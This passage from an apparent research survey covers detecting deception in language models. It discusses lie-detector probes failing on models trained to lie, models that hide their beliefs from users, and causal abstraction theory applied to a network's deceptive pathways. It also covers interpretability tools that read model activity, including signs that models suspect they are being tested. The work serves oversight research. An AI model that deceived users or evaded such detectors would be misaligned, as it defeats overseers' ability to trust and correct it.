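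This can happen in Jayabahu's game. The true bit always matches the answer the task calls for when a model talks to an ally, and is always its opposite when the model talks to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either the true bit or the answer, and no amount of such data can distinguish the two.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival a false answer, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a case where the bit was 1 above a case where it was 0, so chance is 0.5. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

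In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on unseen conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Training on both kinds of conversation avoids the problem in this game, but it requires examples of deception with known true answers, which are hard to find in real cases.

The tests are also less independent than they look. Researchers often use a model's neutral answers to label the examples on which they train or score a probe, so some of the agreement between the probe and the neutral answers comes from the labeling. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note a deeper circularity. We need models that we know are lying to test a lie detector, but we can't know that a model is lying without already having some way to detect it.

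Their survey of seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some might have come to believe the false claim, and others might only have learned to produce it on cue. They therefore trained 13 new models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it to the user. They compared how well detectors worked on these models' lies and on lies that models were prompted to tell. The table gives the median balanced accuracy across models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance.

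| What the detector reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| The network's activity while it writes the message | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| The network's activity while it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave the judge an advantage. The high scores on prompted lies may not be reliable either, since some of those prompts involve role-play and may change what the model believes.

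The best evidence of belief in these experiments comes from what the models do. One model had learned to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The belief affected a task that did not mention gender, so the denial is hard to explain as an error.

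The pattern was not perfect. On questions unlike those in training, the models of this type built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender 78% of the time, and those built on the older Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time. Other researchers had trained an earlier model to assume that the user was female, but it assumed a male user in 23% of cases, so it is doubtful that the model had a settled belief.

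The translation can show that a model relies on a proposition, but it does not rule out role-play, because a model playing someone who believes the proposition would rely on it too. These models may still be playing a part, since Cooney and colleagues made them by writing a prompt that described the behaviour, recording a model as it followed the prompt, and training on the edited transcripts with the prompt removed.

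Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". They think detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing tools, because an auditor can use a detector that picks up general misbehaviour to decide where to look, even if it cannot establish that the model lied.

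## Causal abstraction between detailed and coarse models

When we say that a network believes a claim, or that one of its parts made a decision, we summarise thousands of numbers with a single variable. This replaces a detailed causal model with a coarse one, which may be a bad summary. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one when an intervention has the same result whether we work it out in the detailed model and then summarise, or summarise first and work it out in the coarse model.

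### Setting total cholesterol to 200

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a bad summary. It adds together LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who know only the total. If each kind is either low, at 50, or high, at 150, the possible combinations and their probabilities of heart disease are as follows.

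| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 150 | 300 | 0.3 |

Two diets that both set a patient's total cholesterol to 200 may give different probabilities of heart disease, such as 0.1 and 0.8, so "set the total to 200" has no single result. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial of one diet might report 0.1, and nothing in its data would suggest that the other diet gives 0.8. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that real trials did conflict in this way. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

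We can repair the summary by restricting the interventions. If the available diets change only LDL and keep HDL at 50, a total of 100 always gives 0.4 and a total of 200 always gives 0.8. If they change only HDL and keep LDL at 50, a total of 100 gives 0.4 and a total of 200 gives 0.1. Raising total cholesterol is therefore harmful in the first coarse model and beneficial in the second, and each model is correct for its own diets. A claim about the effect of total cholesterol is incomplete unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

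No restriction would be necessary if the two kinds of cholesterol had the same effect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 when both are low, 0.3 when only one is high, and 0.8 when both are high, so total cholesterol determines it. Total cholesterol still does not determine the probability of another disease in the example, which only HDL causes. A coarse variable can therefore be a good summary for one effect and a bad one for another.

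### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A coarse model is an exact transformation of a detailed one if there are

1. a state map, which assigns a coarse state to every detailed state (for example, by adding LDL and HDL);
2. a set of allowed interventions on the detailed model, and an intervention map that translates each into an intervention on the coarse model;
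3. a match for every allowed intervention, meaning that if we intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcomes with the state map, we get the same probabilities as when we translate the intervention and carry it out on the coarse model.

The intervention map must translate at least one detailed intervention into each coarse intervention. It must also preserve order, so if one detailed intervention keeps all of another's settings and adds more, its translation must keep all the settings of the other's translation. Suppose that X₁ is always 1 without intervention, X₂ varies, and the coarse variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y equal 0. The second step keeps X₂ at 0, but its translation replaces Y = 1 with Y = 0. This is therefore not an exact transformation, even though the probabilities match.

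Averages often make good coarse variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that when many causes have linear effects on many outcomes, one can replace both groups with their averages if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes and every allowed intervention sets all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. They note that in each of their examples, allowing more interventions would break the match between the detailed and coarse models.

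### Abstraction and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition of exact transformation is too permissive. If two unrelated models allow no interventions and each gives all its probability to one setting of its exogenous variables, each is an exact transformation of the other. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require a match for every setting of the exogenous variables, whatever its probability.

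A modeller can also cheat by choosing a convenient intervention map. Suppose that in one model A causes B, because B takes A's value, and in a second model A and B are independent. The only allowed interventions set A in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If the map pairs interventions that set the same value, the results always match, although A causes B in only the first model.

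Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the intervention map from the state map. A detailed intervention translates into a coarse one only if the detailed states it allows map onto exactly the coarse states that the coarse intervention allows. Setting both LDL and HDL translates into setting the total, but setting only LDL to 150 has no translation, because the total could still be 200 or 300.

This gives a series of increasingly strict relations. For an **abstraction**, the modeller may still limit the allowed interventions, so total cholesterol qualifies if every allowed diet sets LDL and holds HDL at 50. A **strong abstraction** must work for every detailed intervention that has a translation, and the translations must cover every possible coarse intervention. Total cholesterol fails because two diets with different results both translate into "set the total to 200". A **constructive abstraction**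 is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and any leftover detailed variables are ignored.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate grouping with an example of 99 voters in three blocks of 33 and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The coarse model has a vote total for each block and a variable for who won. Running an advertisement has an obvious translation into the coarse model, but changing one voter's vote does not, because it fixes only part of a block's total.

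Kinetic and potential energy are an example of why the weaker relations are useful. An object's speed, height and mass determine both energies, but mass contributes to each, so we cannot assign each energy its own group of variables. Changing only the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height. A model with just the two energies is still an abstraction if the allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together.

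### Approximate abstraction

Coarse models in science rarely match detailed ones exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a model of the climate pattern El Niño that replaces maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the Pacific with two coarse variables. The model's predictions are useful but slightly wrong.

To measure the error, the modeller first chooses a distance between coarse states. For each allowed intervention and each setting of the exogenous variables, the modeller then compares the coarse state reached through the detailed model with the one the coarse model predicts. The error is the largest of these distances. If it is zero, the coarse model is an abstraction in the full sense. In the cholesterol example, with both diets allowed, the best single prediction for a total of 200 is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.35 for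 either diet.

The distance between a detailed model and a coarse one depends on what the modeller cares about. A modeller who doesn't care about one of the variables can give errors in it no weight, so two modellers can disagree about how good the same coarse model is.

Counting only the worst case can also be too strict. One could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't work that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore also let the modeller assign probabilities to the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. If three-quarters of the diets that bring total cholesterol to 200 do so through LDL, the predicted probability of heart disease is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. This prediction is accurate only while the mix of diets stays the same.

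### Testing a neural network against an algorithm

A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each neuron's activity. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to ask whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as adding two numbers before adding a third. The algorithm is the coarse model. An alignment map assigns a group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables and specifies which patterns of activity in that group represent each value. They show that we can build any such map in three steps: ignoring some neurons, grouping the rest, and merging patterns of activity into values.

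The table compares the conditions for a network with those of the earlier definitions.

| Relation | State map | Allowed interventions | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact transformation | any function | any set, with a separately chosen intervention map | probabilities of coarse outcomes |
| abstraction | any function that reaches every coarse state | any set that the state map can translate | coarse outcomes at every exogenous setting |
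| constructive abstraction | a separate group of variables for each coarse variable | everything the state map can translate | the same |
| approximate abstraction | as for abstraction | as for abstraction | the same, within a chosen distance |
| network and algorithm | a group of neurons, or of directions, for each variable of the algorithm | setting a group to activity that some input produces | the outputs, in all cases or in a share of them |

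Geiger and colleagues' main example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then checks whether the two agree. To test whether a group of neurons represents the first variable, we use an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false".
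2. Run it on a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle, in which the first pair doesn't match, and record the activity of the group.
3. Run the base input again, with the group set to the recorded activity.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs "true".

If the network also outputs "true", it has passed one test. There are 81 possible inputs, so each variable has 6,561 pairs of base and source input. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of one network by hand so that it follows the algorithm, and they confirmed by computer that every swap matches.

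With swapping, nobody has to guess what a pattern of activity means, because the pattern gets the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same pattern but different values, the alignment fails. Patterns that no input produces get no value.

In trained networks, single neurons rarely represent just one thing. In another example, two neurons carry two yes-or-no inputs in coordinates tilted by 20°, so each neuron's activity depends on both inputs. Swapping one neuron would change a mixture of the two. If we first rotate the activity back by 20°, each new coordinate carries one input, and we can swap it separately.

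**Distributed alignment search** learns the rotation. In the basic step, as described in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), researchers rotate the activity from both inputs, swap the chosen coordinates, and rotate back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that researchers then test the result on new swaps. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with extending the method to large language models in 2023.

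### How GPT-2 adds three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used distributed alignment search to follow a calculation through a network. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it perfectly added three numbers from 1 to 10. They then tested seven coarse models, each with one intermediate variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

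Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 7 + 1 + 5. The seven models predict different answers after the swap.

| What the intermediate variable holds | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| first number | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| second number | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| third number | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| first and second, added | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| second and third, added | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| first and third, added | 12 + 3 = 15 |
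| all three, added | 13 |

After each layer, the network's internal state has 768 numbers for each of the six tokens in the sum, or 4,608 in all. In each layer, Pîslar and colleagues searched for 64, 128 or 256 directions that would behave like the intermediate variable, and the results were similar for all three sizes.

Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be located separately, so GPT-2 had not yet added them. At layer 11, only the causal model with the complete sum fitted. Between those layers, every causal model except the one with the complete sum was only partly accurate. Among the models that add two numbers, the one that adds the first and second fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't see the third number while it processes the second.

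The causal model with the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the network had not added anything. If we replace everything the network stores about all three numbers with what it stores for another input, it gives that input's answer, whether it stores the numbers separately or as a total. Likewise, a causal model with the sum of two numbers can match a network that stores the two separately. A match alone therefore can't show that the network has done the addition. The evidence comes from the layers where the causal models with separate numbers stop matching.

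Pîslar and colleagues conclude that in the middle layers the network holds different quantities for different inputs. They therefore built combined models that apply one coarse model to some inputs, another to others, and none to the rest. A combined model that covers more inputs is a stronger claim about the network but tends to match it less often. On this task and a logic task, the combined models covered more inputs than single models at every level of accuracy. Whether the network has added the first two numbers by a given middle layer may therefore vary from sum to sum.

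### Which statements carry over

If a coarse model is an exact transformation of a detailed one, its predictions about the probabilities of coarse outcomes hold for every allowed intervention, including when someone fixes some variables first and then intervenes on others. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is itself exact, so one can simplify a model in stages.

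Statements about a particular case may not carry over from a detailed model to a coarse one. Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug. In one model, the drug does nothing. In another, it cures everyone who would have stayed ill and prevents everyone else from recovering. The two models predict the same probabilities for every intervention on the drug, so each is an exact transformation of the other. But they differ on whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Rubenstein and colleagues leave such counterfactual questions open. Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction requires the models to match at every exogenous setting, so the answers carry over if the question mentions only coarse variables and allowed interventions.

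Two causal models can give different verdicts about actual causes even when one is an exact transformation of the other. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without loops, dropping a variable that no allowed intervention touches gives an exact transformation. The three-variable model of Suzy, Billy and the bottle is therefore an exact transformation of the five-variable model, as long as no allowed intervention changes whether a rock hits. But the two models give different verdicts on whether Billy's throw was a cause, because the verdict in the five-variable model depends on an intervention that the three-variable model leaves out.

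Tests on neural networks guarantee less. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats matching under swaps as weaker than constructive abstraction, because swaps cover only activity that the network itself produces. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and accept a score below 100%, so the coarse model may be wrong about any particular input. The meaning of a high score also depends on how freely researchers can choose the alignment map, because an unrestricted map can match a network to almost any algorithm.

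Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a match between a network and an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for saying that the network carries out the algorithm. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can fit one network and several parts of a network can fit one algorithm. They therefore ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's internal activity should be no more similar to its own variants' activity than to the other network's.

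They first checked the method on 600 networks that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although every network was at least 96% accurate.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Similarity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. But making the variants required knowing which components matter for the task, and Sun and Toneva took that information from the same earlier studies.

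## Whether verdicts survive a change of level

Two auditors may judge the same network with different causal models, one with variables for its circuits and the other with variables such as "wants to mislead the user". If the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one, the auditors agree on the result of every allowed intervention that both models can represent. They may still disagree about whether the network deceived anyone, because that verdict also depends on beliefs, actual causes and minimal sets of outcomes.

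No published theorem seems to establish when such a verdict carries over from one level to another. Beckers and Halpern mention actual causation across models only as a topic their framework could be used to explore, and later work covers special cases. The derivations below are therefore original except where a source is cited, and they use only the definitions.

### Dependence on the decision

The but-for test carries over between the coarse and detailed models if at least one allowed detailed intervention translates into "the network stays silent". Suppose that in the coarse model the user would not have believed a claim if the network had stayed silent. By the definition of abstraction, any allowed detailed intervention that translates into silence then leads to a detailed state that we summarise as "the user does not believe the claim". The belief therefore depends on the network's decision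 in the detailed model too, and the same reasoning works in reverse.

Without that condition, a coarse model can contain causal relations that the detailed one cannot. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) maps one variable with four values to two yes-or-no variables, and confirms that the resulting model can satisfy Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction. Every intervention on the four-valued variable sets both new variables at once, so a modeller can add an arrow from the first to the second and adjust the exogenous variables so that all the results still match. The first new variable then causes the second in the coarse model, although the detailed model has only one variable.

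A cause in a detailed model can also lack a counterpart in a coarser one. In an election that ends 50 to 49, each winning vote is a but-for cause of the result, but a model with only the vote totals has no variable for individual votes.

### Two pathways to one falsehood

Suppose a network outputs a false sentence if either of two pathways fires. The rote pathway R repeats the sentence, which was common in the training data. The deceptive pathway D produces the same sentence because it will mislead the user. When both fire, as they do in this case, R blocks D's output.

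The coarse model has three variables and one equation, F = max(R, D), where F is 1 if the network utters the falsehood. The detailed model adds a variable for each pathway's output:

- RO = R
- DO = min(D, 1 − RO)
- F = max(RO, DO)

These equations have the same form as those for Suzy's and Billy's rocks, with R in Suzy's place, so here too the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one as long as no allowed intervention sets the outputs.

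We can check D against the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition and against the newer version that Ward and colleagues use, under which we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values.

| Candidate | Coarse model, 2005 version | Coarse model, newer version | Detailed model, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D fires | cause | part of a cause, with R | not a cause |
| R fires | cause | part of a cause, with D | cause |

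Clause 1 holds throughout because both pathways fired and the network output the falsehood. In the coarse model, D satisfies both parts of clause 2 in the 2005 version when R is set to 0, as the lightning did when the match was set to 0. Under the newer version, we cannot set R to 0, so the falsehood still occurs if we change only D. Changing D and R together prevents the falsehood, but changing either one alone does not, so the pair is a minimal cause and D is part of it.

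In the detailed model, D fails clause 2(b) of the 2005 version as Billy's throw did, because with R or RO set to 0 and DO held at its actual value of 0, the falsehood does not occur. Putting DO in W as well does not help, because if we set DO to 0, clause 2(b) fails as before, and if we set DO to 1, the falsehood occurs whether or not D fires, so 2(a) fails. The original 2001 version, which Halpern also describes, has a weaker clause 2(b) but gives the same answers here.

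Under the newer version, R alone is a cause, because we can hold DO at 0 and set R to 0. Clause 3 prevents D from being part of any cause. Changing a set of variables that includes D prevents the falsehood only if the set also includes R, RO or F, and changing that variable alone is enough when we hold DO at 0.

The problem might be that the coarse model leaves out the outputs. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction rules this model out. Under strong abstraction, setting a variable that the coarse model ignores counts as doing nothing, but if only D fires, setting DO to 0 prevents the falsehood and doing nothing does not.

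The reversal returns with a small change, which is to give the coarse model a variable S for the number of outputs that get through, with S = max(R, D) and F = min(S, 1). Setting both outputs then translates into setting S, but setting only one has no translation, because S could still take two values. Every intervention that can be translated gives matching results in the two models, so this is a constructive abstraction, the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's relations. Yet R and D still play identical roles in the coarse model, and D is again a cause or part of one.

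*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* proposes a still stricter relation, in which every coarse equation must also correspond to some combination of detailed ones. This does not appear to help, because S = max(R, D) meets that requirement by corresponding to the two output equations followed by a sum. The verdict changes because the test in the detailed model holds DO fixed while RO varies, and the coarse model merges the two.

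The verdict on intention is more stable in this example. Suppose that D is an agent that cannot see R, and that R fires half the time. D gains 1 from the falsehood and loses 0.1 by firing, so always firing yields 0.9 on average and never firing yields 0.5. If the falsehood were sure to occur whenever R does not fire, never firing would yield 1. Guaranteeing it when R fires would add nothing, so the minimality condition excludes those occasions. In both models, therefore, D does not intentionally cause the falsehood when both pathways fire, although it does when it fires alone. We might call the blocked output a failed attempt to deceive.

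An even coarser model could use one variable for whether at least one pathway fires, and that variable would be a but-for cause of the falsehood. In the detailed model, this cause becomes "R or D fired", which cannot be assessed under the Halpern-Pearl definition because only conjunctions can be causes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalises the definition to cover disjunctions, negations and beliefs, in any kind of model that defines counterfactuals. An auditor could then consistently say that "R or D fired" caused the falsehood, but would not learn whether the deceptive pathway was responsible.

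### When a coarse cause is also a detailed one

There is a one-way result for engineered systems. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) look for the decision that made a controller fail. In their running example, a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. It must first move away from the flag to gain momentum, but the controller accelerates towards the flag and the car never arrives. If we change the first action, the car reaches the flag, so the original action is a cause of the failure.

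Checking every possible run of such a system is slow, so they use two simplified models.

1. They search a small subset of the runs for one in which the cause and then the failure occur, and another in which neither does. Both runs also belong to the full system, so this part carries over automatically.
2. They check clause 2(b), which concerns all relevant runs, in a model that merges similar states and may therefore contain extra runs. If the clause holds for all of those, it holds for the real ones.
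3. If either step fails, they make the simplified model more precise and try again.

They prove that any cause this procedure finds is a cause in the full system. In tests on two learned controllers and an F-16 autopilot simulator, the procedure was several orders of magnitude faster than searching the full model. But it may miss causes or never finish, and they leave out the minimality clause.

The proof also assumes that merging states preserves differences in the variables on the path from cause to effect. The coarse models of the two pathways break this assumption because DO lies on D's path to the falsehood, and these models either drop DO or merge it with RO. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a similar one-way proof for systems that involve chance. That proof requires the effect's lowest probability with the cause, in the abstract model, to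 exceed its highest probability without the cause.

### Intended outcomes and beliefs

The definition of intention combines an inequality with a minimality condition, and only the inequality carries over from the coarse model to the detailed one. When both models give the agent the same choices and utilities, guaranteeing a coarse outcome has the same average value as guaranteeing every detailed outcome it summarises. So if guaranteeing a set of coarse outcomes would make an alternative good enough, guaranteeing the corresponding detailed set would too. But the detailed set may not be minimal, because it has smaller subsets with no counterpart in the coarse model, and one of them may be enough. We can conclude only that the agent intends at least one of the detailed outcomes in at least one setting.

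This can affect outcomes that both models represent in the same way. In the earlier example of the shop's messaging system, an exaggerated message creates urgency and a false belief, and urgency leads to a click worth 1. Suppose the false belief now leads to complaints worth −0.4, the exaggerated message also raises the shop's search ranking, worth 0.5, and exaggerating carries a penalty of 0.2. The exaggerated message is then worth 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, and the plain message is worth 0.

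| Guaranteed while the system sends the plain message | Utility | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| urgent and misinformed state of mind | 0.6 | no |
| higher ranking | 0.5 | no |
| that state of mind and the higher ranking | 1.1 | yes |
| urgency alone | 1.0 | yes |

With one variable for the user's state of mind, we can test only the first three rows, so we conclude that the system intends both the state of mind and the higher ranking. If we split that variable into urgency and belief, urgency is enough by itself, and the system intends neither the belief nor the ranking. The verdict on the ranking changes even though its variable and value are the same in both models.

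Belief in the sense of acceptance has two conditions. The agent must act as it would if it knew the proposition to be true, and it must be disposed to act differently if it knew the proposition to be false. A finer decision variable can break the first condition by revealing a difference between what the agent does and what it would do if it knew the proposition to be true. A coarser variable can break the second by merging the agent's action with the one it would take if it knew the proposition to be false.

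One of the language models that Cooney, Africa and Irving trained to lie denied knowing a user's gender but used feminine endings when it translated her sentence into French. If the only values of its decision are "translates" and "refuses", the language model would decide the same way whatever the user's gender, so the test detects no belief about gender. If the values include the wording of the translation, the test can detect one. A belief verdict carries over from one causal model to another when both divide the agent's decision in the same way and agree on its utilities, its observations and the proposition in question.

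### Mental and algorithmic levels

These derivations assume that a detailed model can contain something like a deceptive pathway. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a post by interpretability researchers, questions this. It concerns strategic deception, in which a system plans to mislead someone on the basis of what it believes and wants. Calling a system strategically deceptive describes it in mental terms, at what the post calls the intentional level. Interpretability research mostly describes the algorithmic level, the steps by which a network produces its output. Nobody has a general account of how the two levels relate, so the post argues that even many more findings about algorithms would probably not by themselves give us a reliable deception detector.

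In the simplest relation, **one variable corresponds to one mental state**. The post's example is the refusal direction, a single variable whose value can be read as "the model has decided to refuse". There is some evidence for this relation, but it is limited, because in the reasoning model described earlier the direction seemed to act largely through the written reasoning. The two-pathway example assumes this kind of correspondence when it gives deception its own pathway.

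A mental state may instead be composed of simpler ones. The post suggests that strategic deception requires a model of the world, a model of oneself, a model of the user, long-term goals and usually an ability to hide one's reasoning. It cites evidence that language models can infer a user's age, gender and education, and to some degree judge what they know. This shows that some of the components exist, but not that they combine into deception. A good teacher also needs a model of the student, so finding one of these components active is weak evidence of an intention to mislead.

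**Redundancy** means that a network represents the same thing in several ways, perhaps depending on how someone phrases a question. The evidence for it comes mainly from work on algorithms. GPT-2 appeared to hold different intermediate quantities for different sums, and researchers have found several parts of one network that fit the same algorithm.

Disabling components one at a time can miss deception when pathways are redundant. Suppose a network has two deceptive pathways, either of which is enough to produce the falsehood. Disabling only one leaves the falsehood in place, so neither counts as a cause under a but-for test, just as neither the lightning nor the match did.

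Finally, a mental state may have only a **tacit representation**, with no variable standing for it. A chess program that searches through possible moves tacitly represents one move as better than another, but we cannot infer this from any single fact about the algorithm. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid follow simple rules, and patterns called gliders travel across the grid although no rule mentions them. The post compares searching for a deception variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is.

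So far, only these analogies support tacit representation for deception, and the post treats it as a serious possibility rather than a finding. If it is correct, no separate group of neurons corresponds to "intends to mislead", so a constructive abstraction is impossible. A weaker abstraction may still exist, as it does for kinetic and potential energy, which share the variable for mass.

Ward and colleagues' definitions can handle tacit representation because they need no variable for a belief or an intention. Looking for a deception circuit might then be Ryle's mistake, but studying circuits could still help us predict what the policy would be in untested situations.

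The post uses a similar test when it says that training a model always to call the sky green does not make it strategically deceptive, because the model would behave the same way whatever it believed. The rote pathway is like that model, whereas the army in the war game would stop bluffing if T never attacked.

### Reading a network in words

Large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team described this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months and towards studying models at "different levels of abstraction". He writes that a full account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text is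 proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The shift is partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of the new tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into text, and the second turns the text back into activity. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activity, and the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of its variance.

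In causal abstraction terms, the first copy works as a state map, with text as the coarse state. A good reconstruction shows that the text retains much of the information, but an abstraction also requires interventions to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". According to the text, Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word such as "mouse".

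These tools describe a network in mental terms without first identifying its algorithm, so they bypass the gap between the levels. Whether the description fits the network then depends on how accurate the text is. The text often gets the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a king whom the prompt never mentions. That may be enough to decide where to investigate, but a verdict of deception needs the details, such as which proposition the network took to be false.

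Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that they have no ground truth for whether a model suspects it is being tested, because they cannot observe its beliefs. They instead confirmed that such suspicions appear in the texts more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic.

Some researchers are more hopeful about the detailed level. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in model size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also thinks we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

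If Cammarata is right, auditors could build much better detailed models, but they would still need a state map from neurons to mental states. Even in the two-pathway example, where we know every equation in the network, the coarse and detailed models disagree about whether the deceptive pathway caused the falsehood.

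## Variables contrived to yield any verdict

An auditor who says that a network intends to mislead someone needs a map from the network's activity to that mental state. Under the definitions of causal abstraction, the map must give matching results under interventions, but it need not be sensible. If auditors may use any map they like, they can find almost any variable in almost any network, including one labelled "intends to deceive". Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

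### Rocks and walls that compute

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out the computations of every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. For example, his argument implies that a rock carries out the computation of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. An object implements an automaton if some mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states makes the changes in the two match.
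2. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because the influences on it from outside keep changing. Over four minutes it passes through four different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄.
3. Physical laws take the rock from each of these states to the next.
4. We may define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄".
5. Under this mapping the rock goes through A, B, A and B, and each state brings about the next. The rock therefore implements the automaton.

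The same steps work for any object and any automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that an object with the right outputs has every internal organisation that could produce them. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program.

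Step 4 seems open to objection because "s₁ or s₃" is such an odd property. Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to rule out odd properties. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. David Lewis answered that some properties, such as greenness, are more natural than others, such as grueness. This would also exclude "s₁ or s₃", but it requires a prior account of which properties are natural, and nobody has one for patterns of activity in a neural network.

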